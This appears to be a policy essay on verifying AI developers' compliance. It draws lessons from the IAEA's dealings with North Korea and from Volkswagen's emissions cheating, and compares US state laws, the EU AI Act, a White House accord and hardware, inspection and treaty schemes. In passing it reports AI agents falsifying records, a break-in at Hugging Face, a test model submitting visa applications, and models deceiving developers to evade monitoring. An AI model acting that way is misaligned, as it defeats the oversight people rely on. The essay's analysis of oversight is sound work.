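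The agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, saw the images in a closed session. According to an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the Board had never had such a presentation, and it persuaded the Board to approve the inspection. North Korea still refused, and on March 12 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On April 1, about nine months after the first discrepancies, the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. In May, the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to comply.

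A year later, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it virtually impossible to determine how much plutonium the reactor had produced. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency was never able to verify the original declaration.

### Volkswagen, 2006 to 2015

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States but could not design an engine that would both attract enough customers and meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The company admitted to cheating instead, in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. From 2006, its engineers developed software, called a defeat device, that recognised the official laboratory test. The test was easy to recognise because it used rollers and a published sequence of speeds. The cars met the limits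 during the test but sometimes emitted 35 times as much on the road.

In 2006, some engineers took their objections to a senior supervisor, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Employees raised concerns again before April 2013, when another supervisor approved a feature that helped the software recognise a test by detecting that nobody was turning the steering wheel. These objections stayed inside the company, and according to the statement, no employee explained the cheating to American regulators until August 2015.

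Official tests did not indicate a problem with Volkswagen either. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) notes that manufacturers themselves had to test cars already on the road, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in real use, and commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on American roads. Two of the three cars they tested were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The third, a BMW, met its targets, which showed that clean diesel engines were possible.

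Volkswagen learned of the results in about March 2014. California's Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software. In October, the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and proposed a recall to update the engine software. According to the Qatar Tribune, the regulators accepted this and let the 2015 models go on sale, and the update eventually reached 280,000 cars. The supposed repair also installed the steering-wheel feature, which made the defeat device better at recognising tests.

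The regulators made a similar mistake with Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In January 2015, California refused to approve some of Audi's larger diesels until the company confirmed they did not have the same problem. Audi falsely assured the regulator on March 24 that they did not, and California approved the cars the next day.

Volkswagen's position weakened when the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models, because it could not sell cars without certificates. On August 18, supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at a meeting in California the next day. An employee departed from the script and explained that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) reports that a book by the journalist Jack Ewing names the employee as Stuart Johnson, and that a senior California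 official confirmed Johnson was the first to reveal the software. On September 3, a supervisor formally admitted that the company had installed a defeat device.

The road tests had revealed the gap 17 months before Johnson spoke, so the insider's contribution was to explain it. No one can know whether Volkswagen would have admitted the cheating anyway to get its 2016 certificates, but the disclosure made further excuses much harder to sustain. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the university's analysis and the regulators' own investigation. The plea documents referred only to an employee, but Johnson's name was public within two years.

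Some Volkswagen employees destroyed documents when they learned that the company was about to order staff to preserve them. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, and prosecutors charged six executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

### From a 4 percent gap to a finding

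Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips usually draws within 1 percent of the power its declared work should need. One month, it draws 4 percent more than that work should need. The extra 0.8 megawatts could run about 800 H100s. That is below the 1,000-chip threshold for each check, but the Verifier can't ignore it, because the same power might run more than 1,000 chips if the hidden work used less power per chip.

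The Verifier asks the developer for an explanation and at the same time orders it to preserve that month's records, to avoid a repeat of Volkswagen's document shredding. The developer blames new cooling pumps, so the Verifier puts a meter on them. If they use 0.8 megawatts, the inquiry ends within days, but suppose they use only 0.2.

A focused investigation traces the other 0.6 megawatts to one hall with 2,000 chips. A software update may have made the declared work there use more power than the Verifier had assumed. To check, the Verifier repeats 60 randomly chosen pieces of that work on its trusted cluster. If they use the extra power, it corrects its estimate and closes the case. If the results match the declaration but the power use is normal, the declared work is probably genuine and something else was using the extra electricity.

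Hourly readings show that the hall drew its full 2 megawatts all month, although the schedule listed it as idle 30 percent of the time. The Verifier separately interviews four people who schedule or maintain the servers. If all four describe the same stress test of new hardware, and the test logs match the meter readings, the developer has left something out of its declaration but has not broken the deployment rule. It corrects the declaration and perhaps pays a small fine. Suppose instead two mention stress tests, while the other two mention a model for a business partner.

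The Verifier now has grounds for a more intrusive check. The developer has to hand over the data that match the fingerprints the network taps recorded during the supposedly idle hours. This time, the test may report which model was running and how many customers it served.

If the model had already passed its evaluation, the developer's only violation is inaccurate reporting. The same is true if the chips were training a model that nobody outside the company could use, because the rule covers deployment, not training. But if an unevaluated model was serving 50,000 customers, the developer broke the rule. The Verifier can support that finding with the power readings and the recomputed answers, without revealing what any of the four employees said.

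If the developer stalls, a regulator could order a pause in that hall alone. This would cost about $96,000 a day, a tenth of the cost of stopping all 20,000 chips. If the developer has deleted the data, the Verifier may never learn which model was running, but it can still find that the developer broke its duty to preserve records.

### Where inquiries break down

This inquiry worked because the same investigators had the meter readings, interviews and network records. In practice, a technical agency might hold the power data while a labour department handles a dismissed engineer's complaint. An auditor might have noticed the odd schedule but be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and an intelligence service might have classified its report on the business partner. Each would have too little evidence to act on. A regime could let all of them send leads to one investigating body, with strict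 limits on what that body sends back, though existing laws may not permit this sharing.

Investigators also have no agreed standard of proof for violations of AI rules. Baker and colleagues mention that 90 percent confidence might be enough, but they mean confidence that the Prover has complied. A Verifier that is 60 percent confident of compliance can neither clear the developer nor credibly announce a violation. It would make sense to require little evidence to question a developer, more to impose a pause, and the most to impose a full penalty.

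In its second finding on North Korea, the IAEA stated that it could not rule out diversion to weapons. AI inspectors could report in the same way when the evidence neither clears a developer nor proves a violation. Volkswagen needed its regulators' approval before it could sell a car, so they could withhold a certificate while serious doubts remained, whereas a criminal conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI regime could likewise require developers to obtain a certificate before deploying a model, so that regulators could delay the launch until their questions were answered.

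A Prover can also refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a violation in its own right, so that a state cannot avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out. But a finding of refusal does not show what inspectors would have found. Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in 2022, and its joint commission with the United States had not met since October 2021. The United States declared Russia noncompliant in January 2023, but without inspections it remained difficult to check whether Russia was keeping to the treaty's limits on warheads.

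Even a well-supported finding may have few consequences. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone. After Iran's secret facilities became known, the Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations eventually led to a deal in 2015. For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses that include sanctions, export controls, matching the violation and even military attack. All of these would also hurt the states that used them, so ideally the threat alone would deter violations.

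North Korea tested such a threat in 1994. When the United States proposed sanctions, it repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. That October, the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors estimated to cost $4 billion. Fischer notes that, in practice, the agreement delayed inspection of the two suspected waste sites by at least five years.

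## Which channels current AI rules contain

No regulator could carry out the inquiry into the 4 percent power gap under the main American and European AI rules as of December 2026. These rules all start with what developers report about themselves. None lets an inspector put a meter on a data center, and only one, an Illinois law, requires yearly outside audits.

### California's published promises

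SB 53, in force since January 2026, made California the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. At the effective speed assumed earlier, the developer with 20,000 AI chips would need about 145 days to reach that threshold with every chip on one training run.

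Only the developer counts those operations. If it reported 9.5 × 10²⁵, it would fall outside the law, and California has no way to check the figure. A power meter with the 10 percent error that Lucid Computing is aiming for would also be too imprecise to show whether the true count was above the law's threshold.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

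If the developer in the example promised in its framework to evaluate every model before launch, skipping an evaluation would break the law, but the same launch might be legal if it had promised less. If its revenue were $400 million, it would not need a framework, though it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check these declarations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to third-party assessment, but the developer need not hire an assessor. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

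The law does more for insiders. Besides the protection for safety staff described earlier, it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates. Protected employees can also go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Members of the public, such as an electrician or a customer, can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

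*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. Regulating early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's approach as a way out of this dilemma, because the disclosures give lawmakers better evidence for the next law.

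So far, California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a data center or test a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk, but must first discover that the statement was false. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

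Several contributors have direct experience of the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California policy report that first set out "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their list of the approach's gaps is therefore more informative than their support for it.

### An audit removed in New York and added in Illinois

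New York included an annual audit requirement in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act but later removed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version under which an independent third party would have audited each large developer's safety protocols every year. The developer would have published a redacted summary and given state officials access to its full protocols.

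Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", the same law firm reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators repealed the whole article and replaced it, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new article has sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking, but none on audits. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

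New York has kept a dedicated regulator. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, an office within the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports, write rules and enforce parts of the law. The department already requires the largest financial companies it supervises to arrange independent audits of their cybersecurity, so its staff know how to use an auditor's work. It is unclear whether the office's rulemaking power is broad enough to bring back audits of AI developers.

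New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. But both states define these incidents narrowly. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists some of the events that count, including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

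The break-in at Hugging Face would be a borderline case. It injured nobody, so the developer would probably have to report it only if the deception clause applied. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but lawyers could argue for months about whether that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A 72-hour deadline doesn't ensure a report if the developer can reasonably conclude that none is required.

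The new act has no section on whistleblowers. Employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This law is broader in some ways than California's special protection because it applies whether or not the employee works on safety.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, which gives auditors time to train.

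A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so an audit for Illinois could also protect people in California and New York. Regulators there would benefit much more if they could read the full report. Two auditors could both meet an independence requirement but have very different levels of access, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays them.

### The European Union can ask to see the model

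The EU AI Act gives its regulator more power to check a developer's declaration than any of the state laws does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer with 20,000 chips could reach that threshold in about two weeks, and would then have another two weeks to notify the European Commission.

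Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also record in their technical documentation the computing used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. Power meters and compute accounting could help to check these quantities, but the Act relies on the developer's figures.

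The Act does not require an outside audit of the developer. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, calls for independent external evaluations of models with systemic risk. It allows exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

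The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

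Of these regimes, the EU's comes closest to the escalating inquiry described earlier. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a suspected risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. Employees can report to the AI Office through their own channel, and their reports can help it decide which documents to request. A developer that refuses evaluators access can be fined for the refusal itself.

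The evaluators would still be testing the model that the developer gave them. If the developer served a different model from 6,000 of its chips, the test would be sound but would not cover that model. The AI Office could compare the supplied model's answers with those of the public service, which might expose the swap but would be unlikely to expose a model that only a private business partner used. Models that a company uses only internally can also fall outside these duties, whereas California at least asks for a summary of their risks.

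The EU has no intelligence service that could fill this gap. Its member states remain responsible for national security, and the Act does not oblige their intelligence agencies to look for violations.

The EU's fines are much larger than California's. The Commission can impose up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose that launching a model before its evaluation would earn a developer an extra $10 million, which it would lose if caught. If its revenue is $1 billion, the largest European fine would be about $30 million, and a 25 percent chance of punishment would make the early launch unprofitable. With California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the chance would have to exceed 91 percent. A law with few ways of detecting violations, such as California's, therefore needs large penalties, but California's are small.

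### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen to ask AI companies for voluntary commitments rather than impose requirements. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four promises. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check these controls. An external auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

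The promises had no dates for more than two months. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced a timetable on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

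The order of these dates is awkward because the auditors could start assessing controls a month before the companies have settled the standards for them. The auditors also have no stated deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also promised to monitor "critical areas", which nobody has defined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

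The auditors report their findings to the board committee. The accord does not guarantee that the government will see them, so the body that can act on an unfavourable report is part of the audited company. A board can dismiss managers, and directors may worry about lawsuits, but the board might also have approved the launch that the auditor objects to.

The accord has no provision for whistleblowers either. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. A stronger internal team might have taken those concerns more seriously, but the accord gives employees no other channel for raising them if the team does not.

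### Intelligence officials without an intelligence channel

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the accord. He chairs the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He and the National Cyber Director also run the task force's working group on the accord (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

So far, the task force depends on what developers tell it, not on spying on them. One of its vice chairs, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Faisal reports that other communication will go through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. American law also limits what intelligence agencies can do at home. The CIA, for example, has no police or subpoena powers.

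The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but if a company never reports an incident, they may not learn of it and so may be unable to punish the company.

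On October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The last topic could include technical verification, but the task force did not discuss new rules at the meeting.

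Security agencies have a more direct role under an executive order from June 2026. Developers can give the agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. The agencies act as expert testers of models that companies choose to submit and do not search for models that companies have hidden.

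The government has coercive powers under other laws. Days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A developer might cooperate with a voluntary scheme because it fears such measures. But export controls don't let the government check whether a developer's account of a model is true.

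### Bills in Congress and Amodei's plan

A bipartisan House bill would turn some of these promises into legal duties. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors took it from the broader Great American AI Act and introduced it separately in July 2026, two months before the accord.

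Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems. The programme would include third-party assessments, and developers would have to hand over material such as code and model weights on request. The bill is closer to the European approach than to the accord, because a public body could demand evidence and would see the results.

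The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors could reintroduce the bills, but a federal audit duty is unlikely to be in force when the accord's first deadlines arrive.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord and wants a law that goes much further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also let the government block risky training and require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

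Evaluators who are present every day could notice things that a yearly audit would miss, such as a sudden change in how the company allocates its chips. Enforcing the waiting period would require this sort of evidence, because a company could break it without releasing anything. Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips finishes a new model and the next morning uses 500 of those chips to run it as a research assistant. Evaluators might see this in the access records or hear about it from staff.

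Devices would be unlikely to reveal this breach. The research work is inference, like much of what the developer is allowed to run. It also uses only 500 chips, 2.5 percent of the total, so power accounting could easily miss them if the developer did not declare the work.

### The channels side by side

The table compares the four laws and the accord. It describes what they require or promise, and individual companies may do more.

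| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | In force for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| What do developers declare? | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, risks of internal use | Much the same, with registration for large developers | Disclosures similar to California's | Technical documentation, training compute, serious incidents | Plans and standards for internal controls |
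| Who audits? | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | Nobody has to; the voluntary code calls for external evaluators | An auditor that the company hires |
| Where can whistleblowers go? | Attorney general, federal authorities or an internal channel | Public bodies, under general state law | Public bodies, under general state law | AI Office and national authorities | No provision |
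| Does anyone verify technically? | No | No | No | No devices; the AI Office can test a model | No |
| What do intelligence agencies do? | No role | No role | No role | No role | Their director chairs the task force |
| What connects the evidence? | Emergency office can pass reports to other agencies | One office receives reports and writes rules | Audits supplement disclosures | Expert alerts can lead to evaluations | Auditors report to a board committee |

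As expected, current regimes rely mostly on people and paperwork. Each begins with a declaration, and most add either an outside assessor or some protection for insiders. None uses signed chip records, network taps, power meters or recomputation. The main exception is the AI Office's power to test models, but this helps with only one of the four checks, whether a declared model obeys the rule. It does not establish that the declaration is complete.

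Current AI rules understandably leave out verification devices, since the equipment is not ready. But legislators could have prepared for these devices, for example by requiring developers to keep the records needed for recomputation or to let a regulator run trials on a few servers.

Undeclared clusters are the largest gap. A developer could omit a site from its reports, and none of these regulators has a routine way to look for it. An employee is the most likely source of evidence. This gap may be tolerable when the developer is a large American company, because its shareholders, lenders and power suppliers would all ask about a building worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but not when it is a hostile government, which could order such groups to keep quiet.

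States have barely begun to arrange checks on each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but each side would hear only what the other chose to report.

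### Whether promises are enough

Trump defends the accord by arguing that the companies know they have to police themselves and that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He also sees AI as a race with China in which there is no second place, and has promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Duball reports a more practical argument from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who thinks technological progress has made the solutions in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A detailed statute could become obsolete too.

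*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the six companies keep their promise, each will have an external auditor about a year before Illinois requires one. They can also change the terms of an audit in weeks if the first attempt goes badly, whereas New York took more than three months to amend a law its governor had already signed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start, and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

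The claim that outsiders cannot examine these models is weaker. METR's investigators learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents in six days, once the company gave them the data. Lack of access limited them at least as much as the complexity of the models did, and a law could give auditors a right to that access.

Critics object to relying on the companies' goodwill. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. The companies had also already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures, so it may change less than the number of new commitments suggests.

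Competition makes Pascal's point more serious. A company that delays a launch because of a bad audit may lose customers to a competitor with a more lenient auditor, so auditors would compete by being lenient, as they did in Gujarat. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit industry, calls for rules for auditors under the accord, partly because careless firms can undercut careful ones. This concern could still be right even though auditors would profit from a larger and more secure market.

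Even some large developers now want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside company evaluations and independent assessment. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

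David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Audits probably don't cost enough to keep newcomers out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost upwards of $1 million, or about 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that earns $400 million a year. A shortage of auditors could do more harm, since a newcomer might wait months for one while the largest companies kept the best teams on permanent contracts.

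Lawmakers who share both worries could start by requiring the auditor to send the full report to a regulator as well as to the board, while leaving companies free to design their own controls, as the accord does. This would add little to the cost of the audit, and the regulator would no longer depend on the company to pass on bad news.

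## Technical, institutional and layered schemes compared

The American and European rules are mild institutional schemes, in which governments check companies mainly through documents and insiders. Researchers have proposed stronger versions for agreements between states, and other schemes that rely on hardware or combine hardware with institutional checks.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Most of the devices described so far record what a chip does for later inspection. A stricter approach is to lock the hardware so that it runs only permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one such proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would attach a small secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips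 the AI chip communicates with. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it.

For the deployment rule, the Verifier could sign a certificate for each model that had passed its risk evaluation. The certificate would include a hash of the model's weights, and the secure processor would let a chip serve a model only if the hash matched. The developer with 20,000 AI chips could not serve an unevaluated model on them, even if every employee kept quiet. However, recognising disguised work is an unsolved problem for this check, as it is for the chips' own logs.

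A cruder lock limits the connections between chips. In one version, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The lock needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see the developer's code. It would help enforce a limit on training but not the deployment rule, since an unevaluated model could still answer users over the slow link.

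### Inspectors, interviews and tips

States could start a purely institutional scheme much sooner. *Summary*, a 2026 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that international inspectors could visit data centers to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The cameras are technical devices, but they show whether chips leave the building, not what the chips compute. States would add declarations, staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which Baker and colleagues think would need relatively little preparation.

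The inspectors' main problem is that they can't see what a computer is computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. An inspector can count the developer's 20,000 chips in an afternoon but has to rely on staff and documents to find out which model the chips are running.

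Physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. If chips cannot securely report their location, inspectors can go and look at them. If nobody can verify what a cluster is doing, inspectors can have it switched off and check that it stays off.

### Six layers and a draft treaty

Baker and colleagues propose a layered scheme with three technical layers and three that rely on people. They expect chip features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and external devices to be the best way to monitor chips already in use.

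Their paper covers methods in much more detail than it covers who would run them. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the institutions in detail. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until this can be done safely, which might take decades. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

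The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The developer in the example could reach that limit in about a day and a half. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

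An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate monitoring and propose technical changes. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body received.

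Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to protection abroad. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation, and mistreating them would also be a violation. The draft includes no rewards, because a government might see these as paying its citizens to betray their country.

A state that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

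The consensus rule is a serious weakness, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. A veto under the AI agreement would look suspicious, but it would not reveal what was inside the building.

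The rules on sharing information could also endanger whistleblowers. The technical body must protect their identities, but it must also pass all relevant information to both governments without filtering it. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a secret Chinese cluster, Beijing could work out who had sent the tip even without the engineer's name. The engineer would be safer going directly to the American government, which the draft also allows.

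### Five violations

The table compares how the three kinds of scheme would handle five violations. It assumes that the devices work as intended, which favors the technical and layered schemes.

| Violation | Purely technical scheme | Purely institutional scheme | Layered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| False training declaration | Memory snapshots may contradict the declaration | Engineers may report it; inspectors would probably miss it | A tip can show which records to recheck |
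| Hidden cluster | Mostly missed, especially if the chips are old | Purchase records, satellites, builders or suppliers may reveal it | Much the same, with some help from location checks on new chips |
| Deployment without the agreed evaluation | Blocked on locked chips | Staff or auditors may notice, but a swapped model could fool them | Blocked or detected on declared chips; people may reveal hidden ones |
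| Concealed incident | Missed | Staff, auditors or victims may reveal it | Stored records can confirm a report |
| Small-scale misuse of an existing model | Almost always missed | Found only by luck or police work | Found only by luck or police work |

The developer might leave dangerous biological data out of its training declaration. A technical scheme could use snapshots of the chips' memory to show that the declared data would not have produced the model, unless the developer had fabricated a convincing training history. An institutional scheme would depend on the engineers who prepared the data to disclose the omission. In a layered scheme, one of those engineers might tell the Verifier which week of training to check, and the Verifier could then recompute it.

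Locked chips do little to reveal a hidden cluster of older chips. New chips could report their approximate location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, and a chip that stopped responding would attract attention. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and fake its location.

Smaller clusters are also harder for institutions to detect. The draft treaty rates how useful each method would be for finding clusters of various sizes in another country. It rates satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful for finding 10,000 H100s, but of no real use for finding 100. It still rates supply-chain tracking, black-market monitoring and whistleblower programmes as very useful at the smaller size. These ratings are judgements, and the one for whistleblowers seems optimistic, since a cluster of 100 chips may need only a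 few staff.

A lock helps most against deployment without the agreed evaluation, because it can prevent the violation instead of just recording it. In an institutional scheme, a developer might submit one model for evaluation and give a different one to a private partner. An auditor reading the release records would find everything in order, and perhaps only a few engineers would know about the swap. If the developer moved the second model to an undeclared site, the lock would no longer help, and the Verifier would again depend on insiders and intelligence.

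The concealed incident is the hardest case for devices. If an evaluated AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the chips are still running a permitted model, so even a lock would not activate. The Verifier would depend on employees, auditors or the hospital to reveal the attack. A layered scheme could then use stored records to confirm what the agent did.

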